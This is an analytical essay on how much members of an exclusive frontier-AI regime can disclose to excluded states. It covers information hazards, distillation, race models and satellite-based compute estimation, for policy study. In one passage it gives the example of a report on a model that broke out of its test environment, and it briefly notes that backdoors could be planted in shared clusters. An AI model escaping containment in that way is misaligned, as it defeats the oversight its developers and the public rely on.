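# Transparency toward excluded states and the risk of spreading dangerous AI capabilities

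## What an exclusive AI regime is and what outsiders ask of it

In an exclusive AI regime, some states, the members, keep the right to develop or use certain kinds of AI and deny it to others. The excluded states are subject to the regime's rules or effects but don't share its rights. Researchers have proposed such regimes because they fear that the wide spread of the most dangerous AI would make cyberattacks easier to carry out and biological weapons easier to build, and would lead to systems that nobody can control. No full regime of this kind exists yet, though export controls on advanced chips, and recently on some models, are partial versions. The difficulty for any such regime is that members ask other states to accept a restriction because of a danger those states cannot inspect, and some of the evidence for the danger is itself dangerous to share.

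Suppose a member of the regime has a model that finds flaws in software at scale, including the software that runs power grids and hospitals around the world. A neighbouring state outside the regime depends on the same software, and its government asks what the model can do. It would be true but useless to reply that the model is very good at finding flaws. A list of the flaws would let the neighbour's engineers repair them, but anyone else who obtained it could attack any system not yet repaired. An account of how the developers trained the model wouldn't help the engineers repair anything and might help a rival build a similar one. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was in a similar position to the neighbour in June 2026, when a US export order cut it off from Anthropic's Mythos (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

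Mythos was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at a given time. A model usually loses that status within about a year. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in chips or in operations (FLOP). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Proliferation, a term from nuclear policy, is the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it.

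### Two proposed regimes

Belfield's own proposal, the Secure Chips Agreement, would contain frontier AI by controlling the chips. It is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. An International AI Agency would write safety and security standards and monitor compliance, and the parties would refuse to sell large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield expects this to work because such chips go out of date within years or even months, which limits the value of stockpiling, and because a handful of allied countries (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) control the supply chain. Ordinary computing would not be restricted, and by Belfield's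 count fewer than one chip in 400,000 would fall under the agreement.

The agreement would exclude any state for as long as it stays out or fails the standard. Belfield thought the most likely outcome was an agency of US allies without China, and expected that large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the arrangement. Belfield also conceded that critics may repeat an old charge against the NPT, that it unfairly divides the world into states that may hold a dangerous capability and states that may not. The agreement would partly answer this charge because, unlike the US export controls of the time, it would offer China a way back in. But that offer is useful only if the excluded state can see what the standard is, what evidence the agency used to judge that state, and whether the members meet the standard themselves.

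The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would exclude far more people. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, proposed it as the world's only project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or surpasses human performance. Governments would forbid everyone else to train a system with more than a fixed amount of compute, as would the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty on superintelligence. Miotti and Wasil recommended a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. In a band just below the cap, developers would need supervision by MAGIC or a regulator it had certified, and below that band they would face no restrictions. MAGIC's staff would need security clearances and would work in closed facilities on an isolated network.

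MAGIC would bar even its signatories' companies and national laboratories from frontier AI development, but the signatories would have scientists at its facility. A state that never signed would have none there, yet it would still be bound by the cap, which is meant to be global. Miotti and Wasil promise democratic oversight and a worldwide distribution of the benefits. How outsiders could confirm either promise depends on what information leaves the closed facility.

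### Why outsiders have a claim to information

A member could reply that it owes non-members nothing. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane made the best-known argument against this view in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. They define legitimacy as the right to rule, which means that officials are justified in making rules and penalizing disobedience, and that the people subject to the rules have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular rule. An institution has a stronger claim to that right if it does not persist in serious injustice, if no feasible alternative would bring significantly greater benefits, and if its conduct matches its stated goals and procedures.

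Outsiders can rarely check any of this directly, because insiders hold the information. Buchanan and Keohane therefore suggest looking at whether officials will answer questions about their compliance with their own procedures, since a refusal may be quite easy to detect even when violations are very hard to detect. They compare the outsider to a used-car buyer, who is entitled to infer that the car is bad if the seller refuses to let a mechanic look at it. Similarly, if an institution's officials persistently withhold what outsiders would need to evaluate it, that alone creates a presumption that the institution is illegitimate.

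Buchanan and Keohane also argue that it is not enough to inform those who already have the power to hold officials responsible. They point out that the World Bank has been highly accountable to its biggest donors, but this did not ensure that anyone considered the interests of the people its rules affect. An exclusive AI regime could have the same problem if its members inspect one another thoroughly but tell the rest of the world very little.

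The presumption in favour of openness is strong but rebuttable. The argument for its strength is that further public discussion can correct the harm of too much openness, while the public has no democratic answer to secret action. This is plausible for trade rules but not for a working method of attacking power grids, because later discussion cannot take the method back. Members of an exclusive AI regime therefore have a rebuttal that trade officials lack, but they have to make it item by item, and it covers only information that would actually spread the dangerous capability. It does not justify hiding the rules by which the members vote.

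Secrecy is a special problem when the people denied information never agreed to the arrangement. Buchanan and Keohane hold that an institution without the ongoing consent of democratic states is presumptively illegitimate. They do not make consent the foundation of legitimacy, because a tyranny has no legitimacy to pass on and a weak democracy often has little choice but to agree. An exclusive regime makes the problem worse. A member that accepted the secrecy rules can vote and can threaten to leave, which gives it some protection if others abuse the secrecy. An excluded state can do neither, and information is almost the only thing members can offer it in place of a vote.

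### What disclosure is for

An excluded state can use information in three ways, and a disclosure that is excellent for one of them can be worthless for another.

The most urgent use of this information is self-protection. In the case of the flaw-finding model, the neighbour's engineers need to know which products to repair, how quickly, and whether attackers already have a similar tool, but not how the model works. They need the warning before an attack, so members can delay it only for a limited time.

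An excluded state also has an interest in checking that members keep their commitments, which may include using the model only for defence, staying under a compute limit, or testing every new version before deploying it. A plain yes from the members might be enough if the excluded state had some reason to believe it, but the members are reporting on themselves. A long and accurate list of repaired flaws would not show the excluded state whether a member had withheld a few others for its intelligence service.

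Outsiders also ask whether their exclusion is still justified. The members' case rests on the claims that the capability is dangerous, that outsiders do not already have it, that its spread would make matters worse, and that no milder restriction would contain it. Any of these can stop being true. Freely available models may catch up, defences may become cheap, or an excluded state may build safeguards as good as any member's. To judge whether the claims still hold, an excluded state's experts need evidence that they can dispute and that members update as the technology changes. This is the most awkward thing for members to supply, because the most convincing way to prove that a model can do something terrible is to show it doing so.

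### Why members withhold

Members may withhold information because it would help others acquire the capability, because they want to protect a military or commercial advantage, or because it would embarrass them. Only the first motive, nonproliferation, follows from the regime's own rationale. States often have good reasons to guard military secrets, with or without AI, but these are ordinary reasons of national interest, and an excluded state is free to weigh them as such.

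The commercial motive has already damaged one arms control effort. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because companies feared for their trade secrets. On embarrassment, Buchanan and Keohane observe that officials generally have an incentive to withhold information that outsiders might later piece together into something damaging.

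Outsiders find it hard to tell these motives for secrecy apart, partly because a single document can involve all of them. For example, a report on a model that broke out of its test environment may describe a technique that is dangerous to publish, a test system whose layout is a trade secret, and two warnings that managers ignored, which are only embarrassing. An official who classifies the whole report on nonproliferation grounds also protects the managers, and the excluded state sees none of the report whatever the motive. A good part of it could be released if someone checked each line for whether it would help a competent reader build or use the capability.

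Members may fairly object that their lead gives them time to make the technology safe, so anything that reduces the lead also reduces safety. This is probably right about training methods, where withholding information serves both safety and the members' wish to stay ahead. But almost any fact about a leading programme is of some use to a rival, so the same argument would justify withholding everything, leaving the excluded state with nothing to evaluate.

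### What governments asked for in September 2026

Governments stated their demands publicly when leaders met for the UN General Assembly. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, counted 128 delegations that raised AI, compared with five that did so four years earlier, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

The most specific requests are in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an appeal that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. The signatories make three demands:

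1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who get enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

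The signed document covers all three uses of disclosure. Incident reports help a state protect itself, verification lets it check on others, and evaluation expertise in every region would let governments judge the danger for themselves. The signatories do not specify who would receive which reports, or in how much detail.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, one of the states Belfield had expected to chafe. The United States and China, which produce the strongest models, did not sign, nor did Britain, France, India or Japan. Most of the pressure for disclosure therefore comes from governments that would receive the information, not from the two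 with the most to disclose. At a Security Council briefing two days after the launch, the US rejected international controls on AI while China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, came closest to describing an exclusive regime from the outside. He took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). He argued that if a few set the pace and restrict the others, a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion. He also asked for confidence-building measures to reduce mistrust and prevent accidental escalation (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological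 exclusion*, 2026). Disclosure could provide some of these measures.

Transparency could not give Barbados what it wants, which is a part in writing the rules. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that AI must be subject to "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", and a state can be fully informed about rules it had no part in shaping. India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, said that each nation has the right to develop its own models in line with its own goals. MAGIC would deny that right outright above the compute cap, and the Secure Chips Agreement would make it conditional on an agency's approval.

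Other governments do not accept that risk should come first. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said on behalf of President Bola Tinubu, before listing what AI could do for health care, education and farming. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate pre-emptively. Neither government is likely to accept exclusion just because members assure it that the danger is real. Both would want to see the evidence and have their own experts challenge it.

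## How disclosure can spread a capability or speed up a race

Information can spread a dangerous capability in several ways, some less obvious than providing instructions. A disclosure with no technical content can also do harm by convincing a rival that it is falling behind, because the rival may then build faster and less carefully.

### Five routes from information to capability

The usual vocabulary comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a philosopher's catalogue of the ways true information can cause harm. Bostrom sorts the hazards partly by the form the information takes and partly by its effect. The catalogue predates today's language models, but most of the ways AI capabilities spread fit its categories.

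Disclosure spreads a capability most directly when it gives readers usable instructions for reproducing it. Bostrom calls such information a data hazard and gives the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen as an example. In AI, the equivalent is code and data complete enough to rebuild a model. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe such a case in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Researchers at the University of Washington designed a model called Grover to generate fake news, so that others could study the threat, and they published the code for building it. A reader with enough compute could then copy the model without needing any original ideas.

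Proof that a capability is possible can also help others develop it. Bostrom treats this as a kind of idea hazard: after the first nuclear explosion, every other government knew that a bomb could work, which made it more likely that someone would copy it. An AI laboratory choosing among a dozen expensive projects does not know which will fail. If a member announces that its model can break into a well-defended network without human help, the laboratory learns that at least one such project can succeed.

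A hint about which approach works also shortens the search. Bostrom points out that an adversary has countless avenues for doing harm and must find the good ones, so drawing attention to a few of them creates a risk, called an attention hazard, even if all of them are already public. Hints in AI can be very short. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, recall that the instruction to "think step by step" significantly improved language models' performance on many tasks. Secrecy can also be a hint, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. A regime's list of forbidden topics therefore needs to be broad enough that it doesn't reveal which ideas are worth pursuing.

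The fourth route is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It requires many good answers from the stronger model, but not knowing how that model was trained. Bostrom's closest category is the template hazard, in which a competitor imitates how a firm works or a person picks up another's habits by example.

Finally, disclosing some details can help someone steal a model. A trained model is a set of computer files, and whoever copies the files has the capability. Bostrom calls information that strengthens an opponent an "enemy hazard". Bucknall and colleagues give an example that matters for any inspection scheme: inspectors who visit a data centre to certify how much compute it holds might also see its security systems.

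### The distillation dispute of 2026

Distillation has caused the most open dispute. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026). The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

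The two sides also differ over how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts come from interested or anonymous sources, and neither includes a measurement that would settle the question.

Whoever is right, the dispute weakens the argument for secrecy that disclosure would spread a capability. A company that sells access to a model gives its customers material for distillation every day, probably far more than any transparency report would contain. It makes little sense for the company to sell answers to the public but refuse to give an excluded government a summary of test scores because the summary would spread the capability. There is a stronger case for withholding full transcripts of tests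 for dangerous capabilities, because they contain answers that the company's safeguards are supposed to block.

### Harmless pieces that are dangerous together

Officials usually judge documents one at a time, so they can miss dangers that come from combining them. Bostrom observes that bioweapons engineers would draw on virology, medicine, genetics and biochemistry, fields that mostly serve peaceful ends.

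Two disclosed facts can help a rival far more together than separately, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rival knows that one of ten training methods will produce a model that finds software flaws at scale, and that the method works at only one of ten sizes of training run. The rival can make only one attempt. If it guesses, its chance of success is 1%. Learning either the method or the size raises that chance to 10%, a gain of 9 percentage points. Learning both raises it to 100%, a gain of 99 points.

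Two officials in different member states could each release one of these facts after an honest review. Checking a document line by line will therefore miss part of the danger unless reviewers also record what each recipient already knows and what several recipients could pool.

### A test of marginal hazard

Members need a way to compare disclosures. The marginal hazard of a disclosure is the danger it adds beyond what the recipient could already learn or do, and a simple product gives a rough estimate of it:

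marginal hazard = (1 − a) × u × m × L

Here a is the chance that the recipient could get the information anyway, and u is how much the information would raise its chance of gaining the capability if the information is new to it. The term m is the chance that the recipient would misuse the capability, and L is the loss that misuse would cause. "The recipient" has to include anyone likely to get the information from the official recipient by leak or theft.

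The table applies the test to three disclosures about a flaw-finding model. All the numbers are invented.

| | Training recipe | Statement that a model crossed a threshold others have already crossed | First ever statement that the threshold can be crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| u | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| m | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| L | $500 billion | $500 billion | $500 billion |
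| Marginal hazard | $6 billion | $25 million | $1.75 billion |

On these numbers, the recipe is 240 times as dangerous as the routine statement. But the same bare statement becomes 70 times as dangerous if it is the first proof that the capability exists. Members therefore can't assume a statement is safe because it is short.

Nobody knows L for a catastrophe to within a factor of ten, so the dollar figures mean little on their own. The test is more useful for ranking disclosures. If two disclosures concern the same capability and the same recipient, m and L cancel, and the comparison depends only on a and u, which technical experts can at least debate.

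The values of *a* and *u* may also depend on who sets them. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets is the main source of power for many of the people who keep them. Such people have a reason to set *a* too low and *u* too high. Every member also has an excuse to set *a* too high, by reasoning that another member will publish the same thing soon. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to disregard that argument and ask which decision they would want the whole field to follow.

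### What defenders gain

The test considers only how information helps attackers, but the same information may help defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe proposed a way to weigh the two effects in 2020, when people were debating whether OpenAI had been right to hold back the full version of its text generator GPT-2.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. The actors who benefit most are in a "Goldilocks zone", as the paper calls it, able to use the knowledge but not to discover it. In the formula, a is low and u is high for these recipients. Which actors fall in this zone depends on the kind of information. A scientific insight mostly helps strong laboratories that narrowly missed it. Code helps weaker ones, and a finished model helps those that could not afford to train their own.

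The same two questions apply to defenders, along with whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to spread. Publishing a centrifuge design in the 1960s would have helped a state make nuclear bombs, but it would not have helped anyone build a better shelter. Defenders have better prospects with software flaws, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically.

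Shevlane and Dafoe were relatively pessimistic about publishing AI research. They argued that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. In their example, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and it would be hard to make them stop. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

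Now that models can find software flaws at scale, disclosing the flaws should be judged separately from disclosing how the models were trained. Repair works well in software, so the case for warning an excluded state's engineers about flaws is strong even by Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning. Their pessimism still applies to disclosing the training method.

A few more invented numbers show how the benefit of disclosure compares with its hazard. Suppose there is a 70% chance that defenders don't already know that such models exist, that a warning would cut an attack's chance of success by one percentage point, and that the chance of an attack is 4%. With the same $500 billion loss, the warning is worth $140 million. That is well above the $25 million hazard of the routine statement but far below the $6 billion hazard of the recipe, which would give defenders little beyond the warning.

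### Which kinds of cooperation leak most

Disclosure often happens through joint work, in which each side sees more than the final document. Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of technical safety work rivals such as the United States and China could share. They considered four risks: the work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage.

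They judged evaluations and shared infrastructure to be the harder areas. Evaluators of a dangerous capability develop techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own models. A precise test also gives a developer who wants the capability a score to aim at. Joint testing may require access to the model itself. A partner could use shared computing clusters for other purposes or plant a backdoor in them. The risk is smaller for general testing software such as the UK AI Safety Institute's Inspect.

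Bucknall and colleagues consider protocols and research on verification safer. Partners who write a common protocol mostly set down what both already know. Verification confirms an existing claim, such as how much compute a training run used, and its designers can limit what the inspector sees. They compare these limits with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. However, a partner who helps design a checking device might build in a way to cheat it.

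The group relied on expert judgement and did not measure actual leaks. It also considered partners working side by side, a closer relationship than most excluded states would have with the members. The ranking is still awkward for an exclusive regime, because outsiders want test results more than almost anything else, and the group ranked testing among the areas where cooperation leaks most.

### When news of a rival's strength speeds up a race

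A member could pass every test so far and still do damage by announcing a large advance. Even if it doesn't reveal how it made the advance, rivals may cut corners to catch up.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

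Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing, so the expected gain is εse/μ. Lowering safety also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en).

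If each team knows only its own capability x, stronger teams take fewer risks, because they are likely to win without them. The winner is reckless only when every team is weak. If teams also know each other's capabilities, their choices depend on the gap Δ between the top two. When the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its own below s − Δ, which would earn it about s − Δ instead of the (1 − e)s it gets by losing. This stops being worthwhile once s falls to Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, which makes closer races more dangerous.

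| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster, low μ | Chance of disaster, higher μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Its own capability x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), if μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), if μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

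For two bitter rivals (e = 1) with μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither knows its own or the other's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know everything. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. Knowing nothing is always safest, but few real governments are in that position, since most have some idea of their own capability. Disclosure moves them from knowing only their own capability to knowing everyone's, and the effect depends on enmity. Even in this model, openness can help when the rivals are not bitter enemies and capability matters little. With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if capabilities are private and 67% if they are public.

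### When openness lowers the risk

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Research rarely works like that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They kept the trade-off between safety and performance for two states but let the weaker performer win some of the time. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

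e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 in k gives a 52% chance of winning when m = 1, 65% when m = 6 and 88% when m = 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins and the public case matches the one in the earlier model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disclosure can have two opposing effects. States may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or they may discover that they are close and cut corners to win. The second effect dominates only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little influence on who wins. In a simulation with high enmity, public information was riskier than private information only when m, the measure of decisiveness, was above 6. Below that level, luck matters more and cutting corners gives close rivals less advantage. Rivals who know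 they are close respond quickly by raising their safety, while those who have to guess adjust more slowly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a field, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the US government could forecast fairly well when it would have one. Decisiveness is probably fairly high in frontier AI in 2026, at least where developers can buy better performance with more compute. Publishing a ranking that shows rivals close together would be most dangerous under those conditions.

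In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The boast did damage because nobody could check it, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. In another of their cases, disclosure had the opposite effect. The launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and it sped up its own satellite programme. These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, since there is only one for each combination of public or private information and large or small gap.

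Both models treat the race as a single choice, so nobody can reward a rival for holding back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop that assumption and let two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A firm's new capabilities stay hidden from its rival for a fixed time. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms won't hold back however open they are, and when it is high enough, they can hold back even with long delays. In between, mutual restraint is possible only if the delay is short, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a large lead before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might extend to the United States and China.

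In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can permanently stop racing but don't know whether their rival is the kind that never stops. When trust is moderate, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can at first discourage early stopping, because each firm prefers to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped. Early stopping becomes stable again only when news travels faster still. A regime that replaces total secrecy with slow, partial reporting between members and a major rival could therefore leave each side waiting for the other to stop.

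### States that cannot compete

Most excluded states are not racing anyone. Suppose that in Armstrong's model capabilities are public, enmity is at its maximum, and the leader has a capability of 1.8, its main rival 1.6 and an excluded state 0.2. The leader's safety level equals its lead over the rival, 0.2, which leaves it with a score of 1.6. The excluded state would score only 0.2 even if it dropped every precaution, so it cannot win and neither of the others has any reason to react to it. Telling it exactly how far behind it is therefore does not change the race.

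If the main rival disappears, the gap becomes 1.6 and the leader can choose complete safety. This resembles Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which a wide and publicly known gap makes a race look futile, even to states such as Argentina and Brazil that have the technical ability to build a bomb. Similarly, in the related model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

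One important limit of these models is that they begin with states already in the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they take entry for granted and that for many states the best choice may be to stay out. Their model therefore cannot be used to predict whether a frightening disclosure would draw a new state in. It also omits other options open to an excluded state, such as stealing or distilling an AI model, buying help from a rival bloc, or attacking the leader before the gap grows. The political scientists Bas and Coe found that the estimated time until a state completes a new weapon predicts preventive war better than the existence of its programme does. A precise timetable may therefore be more provocative than a general statement of capability.

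The racing argument for secrecy is therefore weak when the excluded state is Barbados and strong when it is China, which Belfield thought likely to remain outside the regime he proposed. But a public statement reaches both. Telling weak states nothing would still be a mistake, because they may accept exclusion if they get something in return. *The IAEA Solution* sets out a model of such a bargain, in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The laggard would need to know enough about the technology it was giving up to judge whether the trade was fair.

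### Whether secrecy is futile

Some critics think it is misguided for members to withhold AI know-how because it will spread anyway. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes this argument forcefully. Nuclear weapons require plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to get, and AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved advanced ones into China on a large scale, Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. A trained model is software, and companies have commercial reasons to distribute it widely. Freely available models that are only slightly behind the best ones may be good enough for most purposes, including criminal and military ones.

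In 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding its largest GPT-2 model, two master's students at Brown University replicated it and published their version, partly to show that withholding it was pointless.

Much of this is right, and it rules out any plan that depends on permanent secrecy. But the students had OpenAI's published research to work from. Shevlane and Dafoe respond to this kind of argument by saying that many people can rebuild a model from a paper, but very few could have had the original insight. They also warn against judging by the most capable adversary. A criminal group may not be able to rediscover everything that a major power might.

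Delay has value even when the secret is certain to get out. AI Frontiers concedes that export controls give the controlling country a window of time, and asks how that country will use it. The marginal-hazard test can give a rough dollar value for such a window. Suppose a recipient would work out the training recipe on its own in six months, and publishing it today gives the recipient a 30% chance of having the capability during those months. Suppose also that a recipient with the capability has a 5% chance of misusing it per year, or 2.5% over six months, and that misuse would cause a $500 billion loss. Publishing today then adds 0.30 × 0.025 × $500 billion, or $3.75 billion, to the expected loss. The figure is higher if defenders would have used the six months to repair the systems most at risk, and the members' case for withholding is much stronger if they can show that someone is doing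 that work.

Bostrom considers the possibility that secrecy can keep a country's military technology only about one generation ahead of its enemies'. If so, introducing new generations faster would not lengthen the country's lead and would only hurry both sides towards more destructive weapons. Similarly, members of an exclusive AI regime who withhold their methods to gain time may use up that time if they meanwhile build stronger models as fast as they can.

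## Disclosing total computing power

Compute is the easiest thing for members of an exclusive regime to disclose, because outsiders can already count much of it. A handful of companies supply AI chips, and the largest data centers are visible in satellite images. Members can report compute in increasing detail: a country's total stock of chips, the capacity of each site, the split between training models and running them, the compute used for each training run, and the technical settings of that run. Disclosing totals and the capacities of large sites adds little risk, but figures for individual runs can help a rival.

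### From national totals to technical settings

An outsider who knows a country's total computing power can roughly estimate how much AI it could train and run. Some governments publish such figures. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China aimed for a national capacity of 300 EFLOPS in 2025, or 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second. That target counts operations on 32-bit numbers, whereas most estimates of AI capacity count 8-bit operations, which AI chips perform much faster. Members would therefore need a common unit to make their totals comparable. Analysts mostly use the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a given collection of hardware.

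Figures for each site show how concentrated a country's computing power is. A large training run is easiest on chips that sit close together, so the biggest site gives a rough idea of the biggest run the country could attempt. The split between training and running models is more commercially sensitive, because a company that moves chips from serving customers to training is probably preparing a stronger model. Competitors would like to know this, but they would not learn from it how to build the model.

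Disclosing the compute behind a particular training run adds serious risk, especially if the reader also has the model's test results. A rival can then see how much compute is enough for a given capability. A surprisingly low figure may be the most dangerous, because the rival learns that a method needing less compute exists and that it may already own enough chips to use it. This information is also hard to get elsewhere. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks training compute in a public database of more than 3,200 AI systems, but its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Members could avoid most of the risk by reporting how many runs passed a given size each year, without naming the models.

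Technical settings include the number format, the amount of data in each training step and how the work is divided among the chips. These settings are part of the training recipe. An excluded state doesn't need them to protect itself, check a compute limit or judge whether its exclusion is fair, so members can justifiably withhold them.

### What outsiders can already count

Epoch AI opened its Frontier Data Centers Hub in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the AI compute that suppliers had delivered worldwide (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). The hub now covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power (power for the computing equipment itself). Epoch put the hub's coverage at 46% of the world's working AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

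Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the analysts get from a photograph to a number of chips. They find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, looking for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Local permits often list the generators and the planned buildings. The analysts then measure the cooling equipment, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat:

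IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. To estimate the number of chips, the analysts divide IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by servers and networking. If the owner hasn't disclosed the chip type, the analysts infer it from the chips the owner was buying shortly before the site opened.

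At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, converts to about 212 megawatts. Few estimates are that accurate. In theory the cooling model can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch once mistook one kind of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside to count.

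The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite images with owners' announcements for sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee, and finds inconsistencies. Announcements are therefore not always a better guide than images, and outsiders can use images to check a declaration as well as to fill gaps.

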